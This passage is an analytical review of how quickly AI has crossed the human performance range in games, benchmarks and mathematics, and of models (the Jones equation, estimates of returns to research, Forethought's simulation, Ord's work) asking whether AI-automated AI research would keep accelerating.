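AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains why people would differ in intelligence even if brains were extremely hard to improve. Each generation carries new harmful mutations, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so some people always have more of them than others. The resulting spread depends on the mutation rate and the strength of selection, so we can infer little from it about how hard it is to engineer a better mind. The page also gives reasons to think the range is wide. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. But a ratio of scores doesn't measure engineering effort, so the dates when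 AI passed from below human to above human performance are better evidence.

### How AI Impacts dated five crossings

AI Impacts looked for the year in which AI matched a human beginner and the year in which it matched the best humans.

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| English draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
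| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | about 21 |
| ImageNet | 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 (trained person) | 3 |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses Elo ratings, which measure players by their results against each other. A beginner has about 800 points, and the highest human rating is 2882. The starting date comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. The end date is 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match does not show that a program would earn a higher rating over many games. Using 1997 as the end date would still give a crossing of 40 years.

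Chess programs passed the best humans at much the same pace as they had improved before, without stalling or accelerating. The best program's rating rose about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, and about 47 points a year from Rybka to July 2020, when the record stood at 3558. However, getting better at chess does not make a program better at writing chess programs.

The other games have rougher dates. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts with a program that Arthur Samuel demonstrated on television in 1956 and ends with Chinook, which drew six games against the world champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 before illness forced him to withdraw. For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses that programs were better than beginners by 1987. She ends in 2017 because AlphaGo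 beat the top-ranked player in May and a new version in October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. Korzekwa (2020) gives about 21 years for the video game StarCraft, although his dates are 20 years apart. He ends with DeepMind's AlphaStar beating a strong professional, and notes that the comparison depends on whether the AI may give commands faster than a human hand can.

The exception is ImageNet, a large collection of pictures whose main test gives a program five guesses at what each picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) bases the untrained human level on five people, its authors and some friends, whose median error rate was 19 percent. A neural network called AlexNet beat that in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3 percent. The trained level, 5.1 percent, comes from one person, the better of two annotators who had studied the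 categories. Three years after AlexNet, in 2015, a network reached 4.5 percent. Somebody who practised for years, as chess professionals do, might have done much better, and the crossing would then have taken longer.

Board games might be a special case, since human brains did not evolve to play them and people may vary unusually widely at unnatural tasks. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) considers this explanation and finds that it doesn't fit driving. Driving uses the vision and coordination that brains evolved for, yet self-driving cars at that time seemed to have been stuck for a while between the worst human drivers and the best.

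How long AI takes to cross the human range depends on how fast AI is improving as well as on how wide the range is. AI took decades to cross it in chess and three years in ImageNet. This could be because people differ more at chess, or because image recognition improved faster once researchers used large neural networks. These times are therefore a poor guide to a period in which progress speeds up. They do count against the strong version of the narrow-range argument, which implies that AI should have gone from beginner to champion almost at once even at the old pace of research.

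### How often do technologies jump?

AI could spend decades in the human range on some tasks and still make a sudden leap on others. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measures how often other technologies have made such leaps. It calls them discontinuities and gives their size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new design reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if one step brings 10 to 100 years of progress, large if it brings at least 100, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have included the new point.

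Across 38 trends, AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years of progress, 39 of them large. Many came from trends with poor data, and only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust discontinuity. This share is closer to an upper limit than to an average, because AI Impacts chose technologies that somebody suspected of discontinuous progress. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reviews 50 technologies, finds big discontinuities in 12, and guesses that a closer look would confirm about 4 of the 50, or 8 percent.

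Neither of the two AI trends in the collection jumped. The best chess rating had no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found no discontinuity from AlexNet either, although the trend before it covers only two years of competition results. A field can change direction without a jump that this method detects.

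The ten events described in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) did not all have the same cause. Nuclear weapons used a kind of energy that no earlier explosive had used. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful, and in 1945 they jumped to about 4,500 times as powerful. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had improved steadily since 1903, but their speed did not count towards the Atlantic record until one could fly the 1,600 or so miles. Grace points out that people could have predicted some jumps of this second kind. For example, anyone watching rockets improve in the 1950s could have worked out that a rocket able to cross an ocean must travel far faster than any aeroplane.

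### The crossings of 2025 and 2026

AI has recently gone from below human to above human performance in months or a few years instead of decades. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet helped to design, tests whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to the test's organisers, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Smaller teams made similar progress in the annual competition, which produces programs that anyone can run offline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score rose from 24 to 91 percent in a year.

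AI improved even faster on the next version, ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. When it came out in March 2026, people with no instructions had solved all 135 games, while the best AI model scored 0.37 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports later scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the same standard setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent.

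GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup that was adapted to OpenAI's models and keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next. Its predecessor had already scored 99.9 percent with that kind of setup and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

In mathematics, AI went from unreliable arithmetic in 2020 to a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, in 2025. Brown and colleagues, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), found that OpenAI's GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about one in ten five-digit sums right. A year later, Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would win gold at the Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky more than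 16. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five of the six problems, enough for gold, but missed the sixth. Yudkowsky won the bet, but the result supports his view only modestly, because his estimate was only about twice Christiano's.

AI then moved from contest problems to research. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. An OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). In September, about 10,000 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem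 in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.

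### Jumps, or steady trends seen through a threshold?

Researchers had a similar argument about language models in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored near zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.

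*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues in reply that the scoring produced most of these jumps. If a ten-digit answer counts as right only when every digit is correct, a model that gets each digit right half the time will answer correctly about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 percent accuracy per digit it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 98 percent, 82 percent of the time. Accuracy per digit can therefore rise steadily while the score stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly just by choosing a harsher metric.

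This explains the shape of the curves, but usefulness still changes suddenly, because a bank can't use a ten-digit sum with one wrong digit. The effect is stronger for longer tasks. If an agent can't correct its mistakes and gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it finishes fewer than 1 percent of hundred-step tasks. At 99.9 percent per step, it finishes about 90 percent. AI could therefore become useful for long research projects quite suddenly, even if its reliability had been improving gradually for years.

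ARC-AGI-3's scoring has a threshold of this kind. For each level, the score is the number of actions a good human player needed, divided by the number the AI needed, and then squared. An AI that needs five times as many actions as the human gets 4 percent, and the organisers planned to stop it at about that point. One that needs twice as many gets 25 percent, and one that needs 1.2 times as many gets 69 percent. Much of the rise from near zero to 70 percent may therefore come from going from very wasteful play to slightly wasteful play. The early scores also gave some warning. When the record was only 7.8 percent, Alberto wrote that AI would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued.

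The test setup can also create an apparent jump. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3 percent when it could keep that reasoning and summarise older material. Opus 5 had just roughly quadrupled the record with 30.2 percent, which is below GPT-5.6 Sol's second score, so at least some of that leap came from how the organisers had tested the earlier model.

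A capability index avoids some of these problems because no single test decides the result. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combined 37 benchmarks as of spring 2026 (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index treats the score on each benchmark as an S-shaped function of a model's general ability (Ho et al., *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025), so steady progress in ability makes benchmark scores rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. For example, if each point on the index multiplied the odds of success on some test by 1.8, a rise of 14 points a year would carry a model from 1 to 70 percent in eight months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 took about that long to rise, so the rise could have happened without a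 break in the underlying trend.

A smaller departure from the trend came in November 2026. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's record. At 14 points a year, five points is about four months of progress, and the two models were released just over two months apart. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record about a week later, so the gain was not confined to one company. The gain is still too small to establish a faster trend. Todd made a similar point in the spring about Anthropic's Mythos model, which looked ahead of schedule on Anthropic's own index but not on estimates of its score on Epoch's index. One high score can be due to chance or to an unusually large training run that the developer can't soon repeat.

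A lead of two months is far too small to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, but that standard is too coarse for planning safety work. A ten-year discontinuity on the index would be about 140 points. A jump of one year's progress would not count, yet it would leave safety researchers with a year less than they had planned for.

### What one task shows about general ability

An AI system can outperform people on a test without outperforming them at the activity the test is meant to represent. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that people still recognised objects better than AI models did in real-world use, nine years after AI surpassed people on ImageNet. Training aimed at a test widens this gap. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, its gain over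 its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a Witness game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. ARC Prize cautions, as ASCII.jp reports, that mastering its test does not prove that a system has general intelligence. Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that AI can now solve major problems, but that solving them is only a proxy for understanding.

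*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether minds can be ranked on one scale. If they can't, there is no single moment at which AI becomes as intelligent as a human. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* calls this a quibble, like dismissing the idea of machines larger than people because "largeness" is hard to define. The comparison works for a system that is better than people at everything, but it doesn't help much with current systems, which can prove theorems that defeated mathematicians for decades and still fail at some things most adults can do. For those systems, the useful question is which abilities have passed human level, and in particular whether the ones needed for AI research have.

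Yudkowsky has since accepted that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the apparent level of the village idiot to that of Einstein, though he noted that this was a small part of AI's 75-year history. People largely drove that progress, and AI Impacts allows that the timescale could be much shorter if AI improved itself, even if the human range is as wide as its case studies suggest. If research ran a hundred times as fast, a crossing as long as the one in chess would take about six months.

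## Under what conditions would AI research done by AI keep accelerating?

If AI systems took over all AI research, progress would probably speed up at once, because there would be so many more researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate divides the roughly ten trillion tokens (word fragments) OpenAI could generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that AI models produced in runs of up to eight hours on a benchmark of AI research. It assumes that an AI able to do expert research needs no more computing power to run than today's models.

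An intelligence explosion requires continuing acceleration, not just a one-off speed-up, so each improvement has to bring the next one sooner. Better AI helps by supplying more research labour, but improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Yudkowsky compared the balance between these effects to k, the neutron multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor, but did not try to calculate that balance. Economists have a standard equation for it, and since 2025 several groups have tried to estimate the equation's parameters.

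### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity. In the notation that Ord uses, it is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises. For AI, A usually means the efficiency of the software, so when A doubles, the same chips can do the same work twice over. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The two exponents decide everything that follows:

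- λ measures how much it helps to have more researchers working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones expected it to be lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. At λ = 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a given team would improve the technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the percentage halves each time A doubles.

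Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ L^λ A^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises, so progress keeps slowing. Jones suggested that technology had still grown exponentially because it allowed the population, and with it the number of researchers, to grow exponentially.

AI that can do all the research changes what L depends on. The amount of labour is now the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

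dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is now δ C^λ A^(λ−β). Suppose C stays fixed, so that all progress comes from software. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows down. If they are equal, A grows exponentially.

Most of this literature combines the two exponents into one number, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Acceleration requires r to be greater than 1. r is how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so if twice as much research makes software four times as efficient, r is 2. Ord uses the letter r for a different number, the exponent 1+λ−β, which has the same threshold of 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

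Technology already helps improve technology, as when better chips run better chip-design tools. Chan and colleagues argue that automated AI research would differ in how much of the work AI does. While people do most of it, a software advance speeds up only a small part, but that part grows as AI takes over more tasks. They calculate that once AI does everything, even the present pace of efficiency gains would enlarge the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

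### A worked example

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains the threshold with an example of AI researchers that write papers. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AIs. If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that 18, two AIs take 3 months to finish the first and four AIs take 4.5 months to finish the second, so progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only 50 percent more papers than the last (2, 3, then 4.5), the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

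Under this equation, when A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 1, the ratio between successive doubling times is 2^(1/r − 1). In each case in the table, the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling takes | Length of the first five doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 |
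| 1 | as long as the last | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long as the last | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4 |

At r = 1.5 the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about 29 months. On a graph, A rises towards a vertical asymptote at month 29. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally, since something the equation leaves out will prevent it. The shape still matters to anyone who hopes to respond, because each eightfold gain in efficiency takes about half as long as the one before. The first takes 14.5 months, which is half the total time, the second takes 7.3, and the third takes 3.6.

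AI progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. In one case Eth and Davidson consider, r is only 0.7 but the first doubling takes one month, and software still becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. They think this is roughly as fast as AI improves now from better software and more hardware combined, but it would start from systems that can already do all AI research. If r is 3 and the first doubling also takes one month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

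Steady exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, and nothing in the equation moves r towards that value. This looks like the coincidence that Yudkowsky thought a gradual takeoff would need. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep growth steady deliberately, by putting up barriers when progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted restrictions as Covid cases rose and fell.

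### What is r?

r can be estimated before AI research is fully automated, because human researchers face diminishing returns too. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency has doubled every year and effort every two years, r is 2.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, did this for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They measured effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all on the accelerating side, but their 90 percent probability ranges are wide. The range for language models, which have the highest estimate, is about 1.1 to 3.2. The ranges for the other two fields include 1, and one of them runs from about 0.4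 to 2.7.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that counting papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that most language models use, which owe a lot to work in computer vision. They also had only an average growth rate for output in each field, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant pace. As a different measure of effort, they tried OpenAI's staff and spending on computing power from 2022 to 2025. They put the growth of computing power at about 130 percent a year, of staff at 85 percent and of training efficiency at 110 percent, all as continuously compounded rates. If computing power counts for two thirds of the effort, r comes to about 0.96, which is on the other side of the threshold from the estimate based on paper counts.

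All of these figures come from years when computing power was growing quickly. Ho and Whitfill show that, under a common assumption about how labour and computing power combine, every estimate would fall by about two-thirds, to below 1, if the supply of chips were fixed. The biggest open question about r is whether that assumption is right.

Eth and Davidson looked at more fields and were more willing to adjust the estimates. They report Epoch AI's central estimates of r as 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. These estimates mostly concern efficiency. AI also gains new abilities, and developers use better prompts and tools to improve models after training. After allowing for both, Eth and Davidson put r at about 1 to 4 under present conditions,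 and at about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stopped growing.

#### How soon would research run ten times as fast?

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's figures to calculate how full automation would change the pace of progress. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Epoch AI's data suggest that software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that starting rate, growth would become ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, or roughly 17 months. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This assumes that r stays constant and that no other bottleneck appears.

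The result also depends on the difference between λ and β, which the data hardly pin down. This difference determines how quickly progress accelerates, while the ratio of λ to β determines whether it accelerates at all. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that the ratio is more reliable than either exponent. If we keep the ratio at 1.39 and lower λ to 1, the tenfold pace arrives after about 23 months, or after about three years if λ is 0.6. These times could be too long, because the calculation begins at today's pace and leaves out the initial jump that millions of extra researchers should bring.

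Chan and colleagues give more reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. Some past software improvements, including the transformer architecture behind language models, bring large gains only with a lot of computing power, so the estimates may be too high because part of the apparent software progress is due to hardware. They could also be too low, because most ignore improvements made after the main training run, and because no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius. Economists have tested Jones's equation on growth of a few percent a year, and growth in an intelligence explosion would be far faster.

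I would not conclude from these estimates that r is above 1.

On the central estimates, AI research done by AI is more likely than not to keep accelerating if computing power keeps growing. If computing power stays constant, the chances are much closer to even.

### How much progress would fit into a year?

Even if r starts above 1, it can't stay there, because software on a given set of chips can only get so good. The size of an intelligence explosion therefore depends on where it starts and how far away the ceiling is. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) describes a simulation of this by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. It begins when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's stock of chips never grows. Each run draws its values at random from ranges for three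 main parameters:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work. The range is 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- The distance to the ceiling ranges from 6 to 16 factors of ten in efficiency. Since the effective computing power behind AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

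As efficiency rises, r falls steadily and reaches zero at the ceiling. The length of each doubling follows the rule in the worked example, except that the exponent is p(1/r − 1), where p is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of researchers doubles. Forethought's median for p is 0.3, compared with 1 in the example, so acceleration is much weaker. With median values, software's first doubling takes about 11 days, and the next is only about 3 percent shorter. Progress starts to slow when r drops to 1, which happens once efficiency has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling.

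Forethought puts the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year at about 60 percent, and the chance of fitting in more than ten years at about 20 percent. It puts the chances of the same amounts of progress within four months at about 40 and 10 percent. Three years of progress is roughly the improvement from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT, or from the first ChatGPT to OpenAI's o3, but the progress in these estimates would start with systems that match top human experts at AI research.

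The one-year odds depend mainly on the initial speed-up and surprisingly little on the feedback loop. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress, and ten requires twenty. If the initial speed-up stayed constant for a year, with no effect from r, the chosen range would give a 60 percent chance of reaching six years of software progress and a 17 percent chance of reaching twenty. The simulation gives 57 and 18 percent before rounding. r matters most for the shortest and most dangerous takeoffs. Over four months, the simulation gives 41 and 12 percent, compared with 21 percent and zero without any acceleration.

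#### Are the inputs more than guesses?

The median of 1.2 for r depends heavily on judgement. Forethought starts with Epoch AI's 1.4 for image recognition. It doubles this to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raises it to 4 for improvements after training. It then lowers it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains on ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because many easy gains will have been found by 2030. Without the doubling, which is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, the final figure would be about 0.6.

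When the forecast appeared online, one reader objected that it was far more detailed than the knowledge behind it justified. Forethought had guessed, for instance, that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm might be worth a factor of 3 to 30. The reader asked why the factor could not be 300, or 3 million, since known physical limits hardly rule those out. The reader also worried that people would take the model's formality as evidence for its conclusions.

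Davidson replied that the model is four lines of code, and that the paper is long because it tries to estimate each input from several angles. Writing the assumptions down lets others replace them and see what changes. He conceded that the distance to the ceiling was especially uncertain, and that a wider range would make a very dramatic explosion more likely. Another reader found an error in the calculation behind the upper limit, and Davidson reran the model with a ceiling up to a million times higher. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years in one rose by about 10 percentage points. The three-year forecast is therefore fairly robust to the ceiling, while the ten-year forecast depends partly on the chosen upper limit. Davidson's reply is convincing about the model's usefulness, but he does not answer the question about the factor of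 30.

### Faster than exponential, but without an asymptote

In the standard model, growth is either at most exponential or heads for a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that the model excludes anything in between because A appears in its equation only as a power. If dA/dt is instead proportional to A log A, growth is faster than any exponential, but A stays finite on every date. For example, A might square each year, going from 10 to 100 in the first year, to 10,000 in the second and to 100 million in the third. This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the community grew.

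In models with smooth equations, this kind of growth occurs only under a narrow range of conditions. It becomes the normal case once the model accounts for AI improving in steps. A company has to design, train and test a system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time.

If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate equal to A squared, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If it instead grows in steps of one unit, each new value is the old one plus its square, so the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. This growth is extremely fast, but A is still finite after any finite number of steps, however the step sizes are chosen, because a finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total.

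An asymptote therefore needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that one occurs if and only if the generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the first round takes half a year, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, all of them fit into one year, and even a gain of one point per round produces an asymptote. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, and there is no asymptote however large the gains become.

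The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of the first kind in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. If AI running on those computers did the work of improving them, the first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so the whole series would take four years. Ord considers it highly unlikely that real generation times could approach zero like this. An AI can rewrite the tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out unless the model itself improved.

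In the worked example with r = 1.5, suppose each generation doubles efficiency and takes at least a month. The first eight doublings still take about two years. Without the minimum, later doublings would each take less than a month, so growth settles at one doubling a month. Efficiency no longer has an asymptote at month 29, but it still rises about 4,000-fold a year.

Ord thinks it plausible that progress would be exponential at first, at the speed of human research, and then accelerate as AI takes over and generation times fall. When they can fall no further, growth would be exponential again, but at machine speed. It would finally flatten out as AI approaches a ceiling.

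That ceiling may be lower than the greatest intelligence that physics allows. The best possible neural network may be much worse than the best possible algorithm for the same chips. The available training data leave out much of what people know but never write down, and weaknesses in the AI that starts the process may stall it early. Ord therefore warns against assuming that the result would be perfectly rational or all-knowing, or that every intelligence explosion would end at the same level. None of these models can predict how far above the best human researchers the process would stop.

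### Efficiency and intelligence

The standard model has a more basic limitation: A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of the same AI. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and notes that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably have little effect on the world.

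Researchers get around this by converting gains in ability into an equivalent number of extra copies. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. A reader challenged a similar step in Davidson's work, suggesting that after a few months the best AI researchers might make advances that no number of humans could make in the same time. Davidson agreed that most of the progress would probably come from smarter AI rather than more copies. The simulation takes the measured gain from a slightly abler researcher today and applies it to every further step up in ability. If those steps add more above the human range, progress will be faster than forecast. Ord treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound because AI researchers could also work on intelligence when that would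 help more.

Whether AI progress looks faster than exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo points, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. It is harder to create or remove an asymptote by changing the scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

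Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI stops making mistakes on some set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, but its reliability has only risen to 100 percent. Ord applies this to the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon measures the length of the tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality.

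#### Could anyone tell in advance?

Suppose a company sees its AI improve by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Ord shows that if this pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but have no asymptote, even though such acceleration would point to one in the standard model. The outcome depends on the whole path of growth, which a few months of data can't reveal. A measured r above 1 is some evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but r can fall later, and if it is close to 1, a small measurement error can reverse the forecast.

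Better data would still narrow the range. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Outsiders need these figures to estimate r. Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times. A fall from six months to six weeks, for example, would be useful for regulators to know about even if nobody could agree on how to measure intelligence.

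The threshold at r = 1 also matters less for safety than it does in the mathematics. Ord points out that AI could make research dangerously fast without lasting acceleration. If it made research ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, each year would bring as much progress as a decade of human research. Safety researchers who had expected five years to prepare for a particular system would have six months.

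## What could hold the acceleration back?

Besides researchers, AI research needs chips for experiments, time for training runs, data, and people for whatever AI can't yet do. The estimates that favour lasting acceleration mostly leave out these other inputs. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of a start-up that aims to automate all work, compares talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law and finance. Any input that AI labour cannot replace is a bottleneck, and some bottlenecks would prevent a hard takeoff, while others would only delay or slow it.

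### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test many of their ideas by training models. If each test uses 1,000 chips for a week, a company with 10,000 chips can test ten ideas a week, whether it has a hundred researchers or a million. Economists would call labour and computing power complements in this case, because more of one adds little without more of the other. They are substitutes if extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for instance by choosing tests more carefully, designing smaller ones, or catching mistakes before a run starts.

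The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ percent more computing power per employee. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, the company needs them in fixed proportions.

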